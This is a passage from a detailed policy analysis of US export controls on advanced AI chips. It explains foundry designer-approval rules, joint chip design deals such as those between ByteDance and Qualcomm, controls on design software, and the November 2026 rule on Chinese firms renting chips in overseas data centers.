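Authorized designers are a second, larger group. BIS does not vet them in advance. A company qualifies if it meets these conditions:

- Its headquarters are in Taiwan or in one of two groups of countries, A:1 and A:5, made up mostly of US allies and members of multilateral export control agreements.
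- It is not located in a D:5 country or Macau and has no ultimate parent there.
- It agrees to give the foundry information that the foundry passes on to BIS.

The foundry reports within a month of the end of each quarter. For each authorized designer, it gives a name, an address and a contact, and lists the model numbers and quantities of the chips it sold that fall or are presumed to fall under 3A090.a. It also submits a questionnaire on whether the designer is a genuine business, whether any party to the deal is on a US restricted list, and whether there are other warning signs, such as a customer who overpays or gives a freight company as the final destination. If an answer raises a concern, the foundry has to resolve that concern before going ahead. BIS put the reporting duty on foundries because very few companies can make these chips, while many design them.

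BIS meant this status to be temporary. Under the original rule, designers could hold it without applying for approved status only until April 13, 2026. After that, only designers that had applied would keep it, and only for 180 days after applying. On April 7, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the April 13 date to December 31, 2026, to give companies more time to apply and the bureau more time to process applications. BIS expected the extension to bring in 75 more requests and produce 20 more approved designers.

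A designer that applies on the last day can therefore remain authorized until June 29, 2027. If BIS has not approved it by then, the foundry has to rely on the transistor count, and larger chips will need a license. This would be hard on a small Taiwanese or European company with a legitimate 50-billion-transistor processor if its application is processed slowly. But the deadline is justified, because until it passes, a front company in Japan or Taiwan can claim authorized status without official review as long as it hides its Chinese owner from the foundry.

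A designer's approved or authorized status also affects shipments between factories. A license exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing lets private companies receive controlled chips for development, production or storage if neither they nor their parent companies are based in Macau or a D:5 country. For the most powerful chips, BIS limits the exception to products of approved or authorized designers. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS kept the exception in November 2026. An Nvidia die can therefore go to a packaging plant in Malaysia without an individual license, even though a finished GPU for a Malaysian cloud company now needs one.

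### The 24 packaging companies

BIS also named 24 approved packaging companies, including TSMC, Samsung, ASE and the American company Amkor. Six are South Korean, one is Malaysian and one is Brazilian. Attestations from the approved packagers helped small designers that were not themselves approved.

Some Chinese companies also used this route. Independent packaging and testing companies confirmed that the Chinese companies' chips fell outside the controls, and the foundries then shipped them without a license, according to 박's (2026) summary of Financial Times reporting, *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단*. This was legal if the chips were below the limits. The January 2025 rule had barred Chinese designers from approved and authorized status but left both packaging routes open to them.

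In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also stopped foundries from relying on their own packaging, or on an approved packaging company, if the designer is located in a country for which advanced AI chips need a license or has its ultimate parent there. These are the D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries and five that BIS added at the same time, including Singapore and Malaysia. BIS says the change gives the government "critical oversight" of companies that try to use advanced factories in third countries.

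A Korean trade press article, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), gives a more specific reason. It describes the target as Chinese investors who set up a disguised company in Southeast Asia, divide an AI processor into chips below the transistor limit, and have them made in South Korea or Taiwan. The calculation for the A100 shows that this is technically possible. The use of a Singapore company also has a loose precedent. The South China Morning Post reported in January 2025 that TSMC had dropped PowerAIR, a customer in Singapore, over possible links to Huawei.

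### One order from three designers

Suppose a company orders a 7-nanometer chip with 28 billion transistors and no HBM. TSMC makes and packages it in Taiwan. The chip's actual performance is well below the 3A090 limits, and neither the designer nor the buyer is on the Entity List.

| Designer | Before November 19, 2026 | Since November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese, with no foreign parent | No license | No license |
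| Chinese | No license if TSMC attests to the transistor count | License required |
| Malaysian, with no foreign parent | No license if TSMC attests to the transistor count | License required unless BIS approves the designer |

The Taiwanese company is an authorized designer if it supplies the information for TSMC's reports. TSMC can also attest that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, so the company would not need a license in 2027 even if it missed the December deadline. If a Chinese company owned it, BIS would treat it like the Chinese designer.

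The Chinese company could never be approved or authorized, so it depended on the transistor count. TSMC might also have had to check that the November 2024 letter did not cover the order. The count no longer helps. BIS now presumes that the chip is a data center AI processor, although the chip is the same and TSMC knows as much about it as before.

The Malaysian company is in nearly the same position, although Malaysia is under no US arms embargo. It can't be authorized, because Malaysia is in neither A:1 nor A:5. Unlike the Chinese company, it can apply to become an approved designer, but it has to show a record of compliance and of dealing in advanced chips, and a new company will have little to show. Until BIS decides, TSMC needs a license for each export.

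If the designer is neither approved nor authorized, a foundry or packaging company needs a license to send such chips to any country, according to 이 (2026), in *젠슨황發 美반도체 수출 규제에 삼성·TSCM도 부담*. The Malaysian company's chips would need a license even if a German carmaker had bought them.

The chip in this order has 28 billion transistors, which is under the limit with or without HBM. A chip with 33 billion transistors and no HBM would have exceeded the limit in 2026 and would pass in 2027, but only for designers that can still use the packaging routes.

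### The halt at TSMC and Samsung

As soon as the rule took effect, TSMC told staff to halt affected Chinese orders at 16 nanometers and below unless the customer had a US license, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters (*TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*, The Straits Times, 2026). TSMC said only that it would comply with the new rules as applicable.

Chinese designers can generally still order 28- and 40-nanometer chips from TSMC, as long as the chips use neither HBM nor advanced packaging. Those processes use planar transistors, which the presumption doesn't cover, so TSMC's conditions on memory and packaging go beyond it. A cautious foundry might well add such conditions, because a customer who loses access to 7 nanometers has more reason to combine many older dies.

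TSMC has also started to check its customers more closely. It now examines their places of operation, parent companies, large shareholders, packaging companies and shipping routes. The checks cover orders placed through intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe and Japan as well as Southeast Asia. They might have exposed the Sophgo order, and TSMC can do them without opening a design file.

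Samsung told Chinese customers that it would stop shipping certain processors while it applied for licenses. 박 recounts that the Financial Times named ByteDance and Kunlun, Baidu's AI chip unit, among the customers affected. Samsung did not stop all its shipments to them, and nobody has confirmed how many chips are involved.

TSMC paused deliveries to several Chinese and non-Chinese designers while it checked whether they complied, according to *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China* (Faisal, 2026), which summarizes Nikkei Asia's reporting. Chips already in transit on November 19 could continue under the old terms until December 21.

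The halts show that the old routes mattered. A source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometer process until November 19, though Reuters could not verify how the chips were made. Kunlun designs data center processors. If Samsung was making them without individual licenses, the public evidence doesn't show whether they were below the performance limits and therefore legal, or should have needed a license but were let through because of their transistor count.

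### Phone, television and car chips

Industry's main complaint is that the rule BIS wrote to stop AI processors has caught ordinary electronics. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) lists smartphone, television and car chips as the products at risk. Carmakers and consumer electronics companies use many chips made with 14- and 16-nanometer processes, which are about a decade old. InternetUA's *TSMC призупинила постачання чипів через нові обмеження США* (2026) notes that having few transistors or no HBM no longer guarantees a chip an exemption.

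The complaint is strongest for phone chips. In 2025 Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, introduced its own processor, the XRING O1. TSMC makes it at 3 nanometers, with 19 billion transistors on a 109-square-millimeter die. Its AI unit performs 44 trillion operations per second, which at 8 bits gives a TPP of about 350. That is less than a quarter of the lowest figure in 3A090 and about 7 percent of the limit for chips not meant for data centers. Under the earlier rule, TSMC could have packaged the chip and attested to its size. Now TSMC must presume that the chip is a powerful data center processor, although Xiaomi sells it inside phones and tablets.

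But most Chinese phones don't depend on such chips. Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo buy many of their processors from Qualcomm and MediaTek, both approved designers. The same is true of televisions with chips from MediaTek or Realtek. The rule mainly hurts Chinese companies that design their own chips, and it gives their approved competitors an advantage unrelated to AI.

Car chips are a harder case, because a processor for automated driving does much the same work as an AI chip in a data center. The Chinese carmaker Nio says its NX9031 has more than 50 billion transistors, so it would have failed the old transistor test as well. Xpeng, another carmaker, advertises about 750 trillion operations per second for its Turing chip. If that figure is for dense 8-bit operations, the chip's TPP is 6,000, above the limit even for chips not meant for data centers. Exempting all car chips would therefore let through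 some of the processors that BIS has most reason to examine. Exempting only the many small chips that run dashboards and cameras would be much less risky.

The Bureau of Industry and Security has said little in public that answers the complaint. Its press release on the rule is about data centers and doesn't mention phones, televisions or cars. Its earlier reasoning suggests a reply, though. In January 2025 it argued that most of the foundries' revenue comes from designers in Taiwan and the allied countries, who can usually proceed without a license. For other customers, it held that a foundry can't safely rely on what the customer says a chip is for. A license application leaves that judgment to officials, who can compare the customer's claim with intelligence and with other orders.

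This is a reasonable defense of checking an unknown company's first order. It is a weaker defense of checking a phone processor that anyone can buy in a shop and take apart. Someone in the industry told the Financial Times that the government would probably license consumer phone chips, but that the delay could seriously disrupt production. If so, BIS will spend its time approving harmless chips while their makers miss a product launch. Phone makers usually bring out new models every year, so even a three-month wait would be expensive.

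A size limit alone can't separate AI chips from harmless ones. At the H100's performance density of 19.4, a die as small as Xiaomi's would have a TPP of about 2,100, enough to fall under 3A090.a. BIS is therefore right that a transistor count can miss small AI chips, though most small chips aren't AI chips, as the industry points out.

BIS could settle much of the argument by publishing, for chips caught only by the presumption, how many license applications it received, how long it took to process them, what TPP the chips had and how many turned out to be more powerful than the designer had claimed. If it approved almost all of them after months of waiting and found no false claims, the new restriction would have burdened companies heavily and caught nothing, though it might still have deterred some front companies from applying. If it found even a few designs like Sophgo's, the delays would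 be much easier to justify, since one such order produced at least two million dies. Teardowns would also help, because finding a TSMC or Samsung die with fewer than 30 billion transistors, made after January 2025, in a Chinese AI processor above the legal limits would prove that companies had exploited the old packaging routes.

A laboratory could measure a single chip's performance. BIS already requires an independent American laboratory to test H200s before they go to China, and it could accept a similar test of the first packaged samples of a phone or car chip. A dishonest designer might switch off part of the chip for the test and turn it back on afterward. To catch this, the laboratory would need permission to compare the sample with the design file, and foundries would have to change the contracts that now keep those files closed. BIS is taking comments on the rule until January 19,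 2027, and phone and car companies could offer access to the design files in return for a faster decision.

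## Whether joint chip design stays within the controls

A Chinese company can't become an approved designer, but it can hire one. Broadcom, Qualcomm and MediaTek are all on BIS's list, and journalists have linked all three to data center chips for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Such a deal can be an ordinary purchase of legal chips, or a way for ByteDance to get its own design made by a foundry that would otherwise need a license.

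### What a design partner supplies

The customer usually writes at least part of the chip's logic. The partner adds finished circuit blocks, such as memory controllers, and turns the combined design into a layout. Sending the layout file to the foundry is called "tapeout". The partner also books factory capacity and arranges packaging and testing.

US export law covers goods, software and technology, which means the information needed to develop, make or use a product. It doesn't cover services in general, so a single design contract can include both exports and work that isn't an export:

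| What an American partner does | Treatment under US export law |
|---|---|
| Sends circuit blocks to a customer in China | Export of software or technology to China |
| Sends the finished layout to TSMC | Export of technology to Taiwan |
| Sends the finished layout to the customer | Export of technology to China |
| Reserves factory capacity | No export, although delivering the chips is one |
| Arranges packaging and testing | No export in itself, although shipping the chips across a border is one |

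Whether these exports need a license depends mostly on the chip. Exporting technology to China for a processor above the 3A090 limits requires a license. An American company can normally send the files for a processor below those limits to a civilian Chinese customer without a license, unless the customer is on the Entity List.

US law can also apply to a design drawn in China. If a Beijing company uses American software to lay out a processor that exceeds the limits, it needs a US license to send the layout to a foreign foundry. Since October 2022, Americans have also needed a license to support advanced chip production at factories in China, even if they provide only services. An American engineer at Qualcomm can help prepare a legal ByteDance chip for TSMC in Taiwan, but would need a license to prepare it for SMIC's advanced production lines in Shanghai.

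Remote use of software is less restricted. BIS has long held that a company does not export software by letting foreigners use it on an American server, according to a client alert from the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The users must not be able to download the software or receive any code, license key or controlled technology. A partner could therefore let a Chinese customer run simulations of a joint design without exporting the design software, though the results might be controlled technology.

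### ByteDance and its partners

Almost everything known about ByteDance's chip deals comes from anonymous sources. In June 2024, two of them told Reuters that ByteDance and Broadcom were developing a 5-nanometer AI processor. They said the chip would comply with US rules and TSMC would make it, though not that year, according to the Reuters report in The Edge Malaysia. Design work was well under way, but tapeout had not begun. Neither ByteDance nor Broadcom responded to Reuters. Broadcom had publicly confirmed only that ByteDance bought its network switches and switch chips.

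No public evidence shows that TSMC made the processor. The Commerce Department's November 2024 letter to TSMC may have ended the project or forced a redesign. In February 2026, sources told Reuters that ByteDance was negotiating with Samsung to make an in-house AI chip. ByteDance said the information about its chip project was inaccurate but did not say what was wrong with it.

In May 2026, Bloomberg's sources described a larger deal between ByteDance and Qualcomm, summarized in The Next Web's *The Qualcomm-ByteDance ASIC deal works around US export controls by design*. ByteDance would buy millions of Qualcomm's application-specific chips, which handle a narrower range of tasks than a GPU, to run its AI agents. Qualcomm would also begin volume production of a chip that ByteDance had already designed. Both products would stay below the US performance limits. Qualcomm declined to comment.

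In June, four people told Reuters that Qualcomm was in talks to design custom chips for ByteDance. The designs would draw partly on technology from AlphaWave Semi, a high-speed link specialist that Qualcomm had bought for about $2.4 billion. One source mentioned video processors, with mass production by the end of the year. Constantin's *Qualcomm in talks to design custom chips for ByteDance* (2026) reports that the companies had signed nothing, and InfoQuest's *Qualcomm เจรจาออกแบบชิปเฉพาะให้ ByteDance* (2026) adds that ByteDance may have been considering other partners. The May and June reports could describe different chips, or Bloomberg's sources may have presented an unfinished negotiation as a completed deal.

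*ByteDance targets early next year for next-generation CPU* (Chen, 2026) reports that Qualcomm was also helping ByteDance speed up work on a general-purpose processor and secure foundry capacity for it. A listed partner would be useful because server processors are large. Alibaba's Yitian 710, from 2021, has 60 billion transistors, twice the foundry rule's 2026 limit. ByteDance would have needed an approved partner or a license for a processor of that size even before November, although such a processor isn't an AI accelerator.

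In the latest report, from October 2026, Bloomberg wrote that ByteDance was in advanced talks to buy custom data center chips from the Taiwanese company MediaTek (TechNode, *ByteDance nears deal to buy MediaTek’s custom AI chips for data centers*, 2026). Reuters could not immediately verify this (Manoj, *ByteDance nears chip supply deal with MediaTek for data centres*, 2026). The companies had not settled the number of chips, but the deal could make ByteDance the second-largest customer of MediaTek's custom chip business, after Google's parent Alphabet. DoNews also reports that ByteDance was considering capital spending of up to $70 billion that year, more than twice the 2025 figure (*消息称字节跳动洽谈采购联发科 AI 芯片用于数据中心*, 2026).

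ByteDance needs such suppliers partly because, according to two employees who spoke to The Information, Chinese regulators blocked it from using Nvidia chips in new data centers. But Beijing could also object to Qualcomm's chips. In *Qualcomm plans China-specific data center chips*, James (2026) writes that buyers are being "nudged" toward the Chinese chip designers Huawei and Cambricon.

Neither Qualcomm nor ByteDance has publicly explained how the November 19 rule affects their deal. The only reported effect on ByteDance is Samsung's partial halt. If ByteDance ordered the affected processors directly, the halt is weak evidence of how the rule applies to its deal with Qualcomm. If a listed partner ordered them, Samsung evidently did not think the partner's status was enough to continue production.

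### Chinese designers that slowed their own chips

Some Chinese designers tried to keep their access to TSMC without an American partner. Biren, a Shanghai GPU designer, had advertised that its BR100 chip could exchange data with other chips at 640 gigabytes per second, above the 600-gigabyte limit set in October 2022. The Financial Times found that the company's website later listed the speed as 576.

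The change protected Biren only until October 2023, when BIS added the company to the Entity List under footnote 4. TSMC therefore needs a license to make even slow chips for it.

Two other Shanghai companies, MetaX and Enflame, submitted less powerful designs to TSMC in late 2023, Reuters reported in June 2024, citing unnamed sources. MetaX's less powerful chip was the C280, which it introduced after running out of its stronger C500. MetaX later turned to Chinese suppliers for a newer GPU, the C600. A designer can meet the current limit by slowing its chip, but BIS can still change the limit or restrict the designer itself.

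### Who counts as the designer

The foundry rule makes this question decisive. Qualcomm's attestation can overcome the presumption that a chip is an advanced AI processor, but ByteDance's can't.

BIS defines approved and authorized designers by list, headquarters and ownership. Those definitions give no test for cases in which two companies share the work. The reported Qualcomm deals could involve several arrangements:

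| Arrangement | Who writes the logic | Who makes the layout | Likely designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance buys a standard Qualcomm chip | Qualcomm | Qualcomm | Qualcomm |
| Qualcomm designs a chip to ByteDance's requirements | Mostly Qualcomm | Qualcomm | Probably Qualcomm |
| Qualcomm completes ByteDance's design | ByteDance | Partly or wholly Qualcomm | Unclear |
| Qualcomm only places the order | ByteDance | ByteDance | ByteDance |

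The third arrangement is the difficult one, and it is close to what Bloomberg's sources described. Qualcomm can argue that it is the designer because it turns the code into something a foundry can make. It also has the layout and the simulation results, so it can calculate the chip's performance. BIS created the approved list because it wanted attestations from companies it trusts, and Qualcomm would risk heavy penalties and its place on the list if it lied.

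The argument against Qualcomm is that ByteDance defined the chip and will own the result. ByteDance could also mislead Qualcomm under pressure from Beijing, and the same risk keeps Chinese companies off the approved list. A partner that receives finished logic may not know whether the customer can later switch on circuits that were off during testing.

The second argument seems stronger when ByteDance has finished the design before Qualcomm starts. If the argument were wrong even in that case, any company on the list could sell its status to a Chinese customer along with a few months of layout work, and the November restriction would mainly affect Chinese companies that can't afford a partner. But BIS hasn't endorsed this argument, and a foundry that accepted Qualcomm's attestation in good faith would have a reasonable defense.

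If ByteDance is the designer, the rules could make the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) less willing to license its chip than an H200, even if the chip had only a tenth of the H200's computing power. The case-by-case review that BIS introduced in January 2026 covers only chips that were then on sale in the United States, which excludes a custom chip for a single Chinese buyer. BIS could still make an exception, but ByteDance would have little basis for planning on one.

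BIS could answer the question in its final rule, after comments close in January 2027, or in a published opinion on a particular deal. Under one possible test, BIS would check whether any company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau wrote a substantial part of the logic, regardless of which company is called the "designer". If so, the foundry would need a license or an independent measurement of the chip. Qualcomm could still sell its own products, and BIS would not have to decide how much layout work makes a company the designer.

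### Arm's cores and the design software

Governments can also restrict what goes into a design. Arm's Neoverse V series contains its fastest server cores, the parts of a processor that carry out instructions. In December 2022 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba could not get Neoverse V cores because Arm had concluded that the United States and Britain would not license the sale. Arm confirmed in its 2023 share prospectus that its most powerful Neoverse designs need export licenses for China.

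This restriction slows Chinese companies more than it stops them. They can license Arm's less powerful N series and put more cores on a chip, as Alibaba did with its 128-core Yitian 710. They can also design their own cores, either under a broader Arm license or with RISC-V, an instruction set that anyone may use for free. The control applies to a core's design files and doesn't automatically cover every chip that contains the core, so a partner with powerful cores could in principle sell ByteDance finished server processors without giving it the designs.

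Restrictions on design software affect far more products. Since August 2022 BIS has required a license to send China software specially designed for chips with gate-all-around transistors, the type TSMC uses in its 2-nanometer process. In late May 2025 BIS sent letters to Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens requiring licenses for almost all their chip design software for China, including tools for ordinary phone and car chips. Synopsys told its staff in China to stop sales and services.

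BIS withdrew the restrictions on July 2, about six weeks after the first letter, as part of a trade agreement with China. The halt was short compared with the time it takes to design a chip, and Chinese engineers could keep using software they already had. But in September, Synopsys said new export restrictions had disrupted the start of design projects in China and named this as one reason for weak sales of circuit blocks. The company earned about 16 percent of its fiscal 2024 revenue in China.

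A longer halt would probably do serious damage. The three companies dominate the Chinese market too, and designers need regular updates because foundries keep changing the data that the tools use. But software controls can't distinguish an AI processor from a television chip unless BIS also reviews the design. They also give Chinese customers a reason to finance local competitors such as Empyrean.

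Export controls on chip design software make foreign partners more useful to Chinese companies. If Qualcomm does the layout with its own Synopsys licenses, ByteDance doesn't need to import those tools for that part of the work. A ban on software sales would therefore push some Chinese companies toward joint design, unless BIS also restricted the resulting chips.

### Newcomers outside China

American AI companies also hire design partners. In October 2025 OpenAI announced plans to design AI processors and develop them with Broadcom, enough to use 10 gigawatts of power. Anthropic has discussed having Samsung make a custom AI chip, according to The Information. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among the 33 companies that BIS originally approved, although Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Tesla were.

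A processor that these newcomers build to compete with Nvidia's will be far above the 3A090 limits, so designer status has little to do with proving that the chip is weak. It matters because it lets the foundry send unfinished chips to packaging plants abroad under the Advanced Compute Manufacturing exception. Without it, the foundry could need a license for each such export. Shipments into the United States are not exports, so a company that had its chips packaged in Taiwan and used them only in the United States would have less trouble than one with packaging plants or data centers in several countries.

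American and most allied newcomers can count as authorized designers for now, but they too must apply for approval by the December deadline. Companies apply by requesting an advisory opinion, according to ArentFox Schiff. OpenAI can easily pay lawyers to do this, but applying may be a burden for a ten-person startup with one chip.

Israeli startups are in a harder position because Israel is in neither of the country groups whose companies can be authorized. A large AI processor would also exceed the transistor limit, so an Israeli designer without approval needs either a license or a partner that BIS accepts as the designer.

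A partner's regulatory status can therefore matter as much as its engineering. BIS has approved Broadcom as a designer but Samsung only as a packaging company. A startup working with Broadcom could use Broadcom's approval if BIS treated Broadcom as the chip's designer, but a startup that designed its own chip and took it straight to Samsung would need its own approval. Approved companies can charge for this advantage.

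If BIS always treated the company with the original idea as the designer, deals such as Qualcomm's with ByteDance would be harder, but OpenAI and every smaller newcomer would also have to go through the approval process. A test based on Chinese involvement would avoid most of that burden, provided that the design partner checks who owns its customer.

### Designing to the limit

Nvidia built the H20 to fit just under the 2023 limits. James reports that Qualcomm similarly plans to include weaker accelerators for China in its new Dragonfly line of data center products, keeping them within the export thresholds.

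One view is that jointly designing a chip below the limits is simply compliance. BIS set numerical limits so that companies could tell in advance what they may sell, and it decided to allow chips below them. A company that spends years developing a legal product can fairly object if officials later call it evasion. The Next Web describes the Qualcomm deal as "politically defensible" in a way that selling China Nvidia's best GPUs is not. If BIS thinks the permitted chips are too powerful, it can lower the limits for everyone.

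The opposing view is based on what the chips do together. Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary under President Biden, warned chip companies in December 2023 that if they redesigned a chip around a cutoff so that it could still do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day." BIS had just restricted Nvidia's H800 in much the same way, and it did the same to the H20 in 2025, under President Trump.

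The most important threshold for custom chips may be a TPP of 1,600, below which BIS applies no limit on performance density. A designer can therefore use a small die on a modern process. At the H100's performance density, a chip just under the threshold would need a die of only about 82 square millimeters. Two such chips in separate packages would have about a third more computing power than an H20 and use a fifth as much silicon. The buyer would still have to connect them, which uses power and slows work the chips share.

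Nobody has published specifications for the chips Qualcomm is designing for ByteDance, so they may be weaker than this. But if ByteDance bought two million chips just under 1,600, they would together have about as much raw computing power as 200,000 H100s. That is close to Huawei's entire 2025 production, by the upper estimate BIS gave Congress, so the deal could be large enough to matter. The H200 licenses approved by May 2026 would add more than four times as much.

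Small chips are also better suited to running models than to training the largest ones, because training requires thousands of processors to exchange data constantly. Supporters of the controls who worry mainly about training can therefore tolerate more small chips than those who worry about cyberattacks by large numbers of AI agents, which require running many copies of a model. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule on rented computing exempted commercial recommendation systems, such as those in social media apps. Bloomberg's sources said that ByteDance wanted Qualcomm's chips for AI agents, which that exemption doesn't obviously cover.

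Selling a chip below the limits is lawful if the buyer, the use and the route through the foundry are lawful too. Whether such sales defeat the purpose of the controls depends on whether BIS wants to restrict individual powerful chips or China's total computing power. BIS has been inconsistent about this. Its threshold for rented computing is a combined TPP of 12 million, equal to about 7,500 chips with a TPP just under 1,600 each. Yet ByteDance can buy millions of such chips, because 3A090 applies to each chip separately.

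To judge the limit, BIS most needs to know how many near-limit chips Chinese companies receive, what TPP and memory bandwidth those chips have, and whether developers train leading models on them. The limit would clearly have failed if ByteDance trained a model close to the American frontier mainly on Qualcomm or MediaTek chips, but BIS would have much less reason to change it if the chips mostly ran small models and video software. BIS probably can't tell which is happening from the reports it now collects. Foundries have to report the controlled chips they sell for authorized designers, but not chips below the limits from an approved company such as Qualcomm.

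## Whether renting chips abroad undoes the controls

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally use Nvidia's best processors as long as someone else owned them and they stayed outside China.

### How a rental worked

Suppose a Malaysian cloud company bought 5,000 H100s in early 2026. It had no Chinese parent, and Malaysia was not yet a restricted destination, so the seller needed no license. The company installed the servers in Johor and leased them to Moonshot, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models. Moonshot's engineers logged in from China, loaded their code, trained a model and downloaded its weights, while the chips stayed in Johor.

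Companies that rent chips abroad have sometimes carried their training data there by hand. In June 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in Malaysia.

Several companies may stand between the chip's seller and its user. In Southeast Asia, 84 percent of data centers are "colocation" sites, according to *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026). The operator supplies the building, power and cooling, and tenants bring the servers. If a tenant is a cloud company that rents its servers to others, the operator may not know who is training what.

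### How much computing China rented

No government publishes a count, but Garcia Herrero, an economist who specializes in Asia, estimates that 32 percent of live data center capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China. The estimate is based only on known owners and tenants. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the share would be 63 percent.

Both figures measure data center capacity, which includes ordinary servers, rather than rented AI computing. A building can also count as China-linked because of its owner, even if its tenants come from elsewhere.

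The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that computing power rented abroad made up 23 percent of China's total in 2026 and could reach 32 percent by 2027. Garcia Herrero, who quotes these figures without the method behind them, adds that Southeast Asia supplies two thirds of the rented computing power, which would be about 15 percent of China's total in 2026.

A national average probably understates how much rentals mattered for training the best models. Some of the chips abroad were newer than any BIS would license for China, and some developers own few chips. Jing Yang, Asia bureau chief at The Information, said in an interview that DeepSeek and Moonshot have more money than computing power to spend it on (Leong 2026, *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang*).

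Moonshot's Kimi K3 model drew official attention to Chinese developers renting Nvidia chips overseas. By August 2026 BIS was mapping how they did it, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) summarizes a November 12 Reuters story based on three unnamed sources. Some Chinese companies had asked data center operators to reserve capacity, and a major Chinese cloud provider was discussing whether to do the same. The House had already passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to restrict rented computing, and the companies feared that the scandal around Jensen Huang would help it become law. BIS released its own rule four days after the Reuters story.

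### What the new control covers

The rule controls the movement and use of the chip, not the rental contract itself. A company needs a license to export a chip, send it on to another country or transfer it within one if it has "knowledge" that the chip is going to a data center that will supply computing power with a combined TPP of more than 12 million to a company from China, Macau or another D:5 country. The rule covers the processors in 3A090 and products that contain them, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately.

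"Knowledge" has the same broad meaning here as in the rest of US export law. A server maker that ships 20,000 GPUs to a small operator in Johor whose only known customer is ByteDance can't avoid the rule by not asking who will use them. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects exporters, foundries and data centers to look into who owns their customers, directly and indirectly.

Like the 2023 control on sales, the rule classifies customers by where their headquarters and ultimate parent are, so ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary counts as Chinese. It also covers indirect access, which should include a Chinese developer that rents through a middleman. A start-up that Chinese founders move to Singapore, with no parent company left in China, seems to fall outside the definition.

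An operator can't stay below the threshold just by spreading one customer over several buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule adds up "linked data centers", meaning sites whose networks share resources, balance work and copy data as one system. It doesn't combine unconnected sites with separate owners, so a developer could rent a little under the limit from each of ten such operators. This would be workable for running a finished model but poor for training a large one, because training requires the chips to exchange data constantly.

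The rule also applies after chips are delivered. If a data center bought its chips to serve Malaysian banks and later leases them to Alibaba, it needs a license for the new lease, even if it had no part in the original export. The export regulations already treat a change of use or user within a foreign country as a transfer, which gives BIS a legal basis for requiring the license even though the servers don't move. Morrison Foerster notes that companies can't rely on the usual exemption for foreign products with only a small share of American content.

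Data centers that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". The threat reflects BIS's limited power over chips already running in a data center, since it can do much more about the operator's next delivery. The 90 days cover operators that were already providing the computing, so a Chinese company that had only reserved capacity before the rule may not benefit.

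Commercial recommender systems, the software that picks videos for TikTok users or products for online shoppers, are exempt. The Bureau of Industry and Security says they don't pose the same threat. But ByteDance could use the same GPUs to recommend videos in the evening and train a language model at night, so the exemption works only if someone checks what the chips are used for.

The bureau will review license applications case by case. This is more lenient than its policy on physical sales, under which it presumes it will deny a license to sell a Blackwell chip to China.

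### Twelve million TPP in chips

The rule's threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a Chinese customer can rent 757 of them before the rule applies (12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96).

| Chip | Dense speed × bit length | TPP | Chips that reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 4,500 × 8 | 36,000 | 334 |
| GB300 | 15,000 × 4 | 60,000 | about 200 |
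| Rubin | 35,000 × 4 | 140,000 | 86 |

Speeds are in trillions of operations per second. Nvidia sells Rubin GPUs in racks of 72, so the limit is a little more than one rack. Nvidia also advertises a higher speed of 50,000 trillion operations per second for running finished models. If BIS used that figure, a single rack would exceed the limit.

The limit is equivalent to 95 H100 servers, which draw roughly a megawatt, while large data centers draw hundreds of megawatts. The 300 servers in Malaysia would have been about three times the limit if each held eight H100s. Garcia Herrero calls the threshold low and says it covers almost any AI data center, but it applies to the computing supplied to covered customers, not the data center's size. An operator with 50,000 H100s could still rent 700 of them to a Chinese company without exceeding the limit.

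A cluster of 757 H100s could do the main training of DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, in about five months. DeepSeek reported that this training took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which compute as fast as H100s, so 757 chips would need about 3,680 hours. Leading models now need far more computing than V3 did, so the threshold would rule out training a competitive model but still allow a good deal of research.

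TPP measures speed, not the total amount of computing. On its face, the rule therefore allows a customer to rent 700 H100s for five years but not 800 for a week. Because the limit is fixed, it will allow fewer chips as each generation gets faster, until an operator could need a license to rent out one machine.

### The license requirement for five countries

The second part of the rule applies no matter who the final customer is. Sellers now need a license to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and the Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, as long as the seller reports the transactions. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*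 (Stan, 2026).

The exemption doesn't release American companies from the remote access control. These examples show how the two requirements combine for a new shipment of chips:

| Operator and place | Main customer | License |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian company, Johor | Malaysian banks | Yes, because of the destination |
| American company, Johor | Malaysian banks | No, if the seller reports |
| American company, Johor | Alibaba, 5,000 H100s | Yes, because of the customer |
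| Japanese company, Osaka | Alibaba, 5,000 H100s | Yes, because of the customer |
| Japanese company, Osaka | Alibaba, 500 H100s | No, if it has no other covered customers |
| American company, Virginia | Alibaba, 5,000 H100s | No, because the chips stay in the United States |

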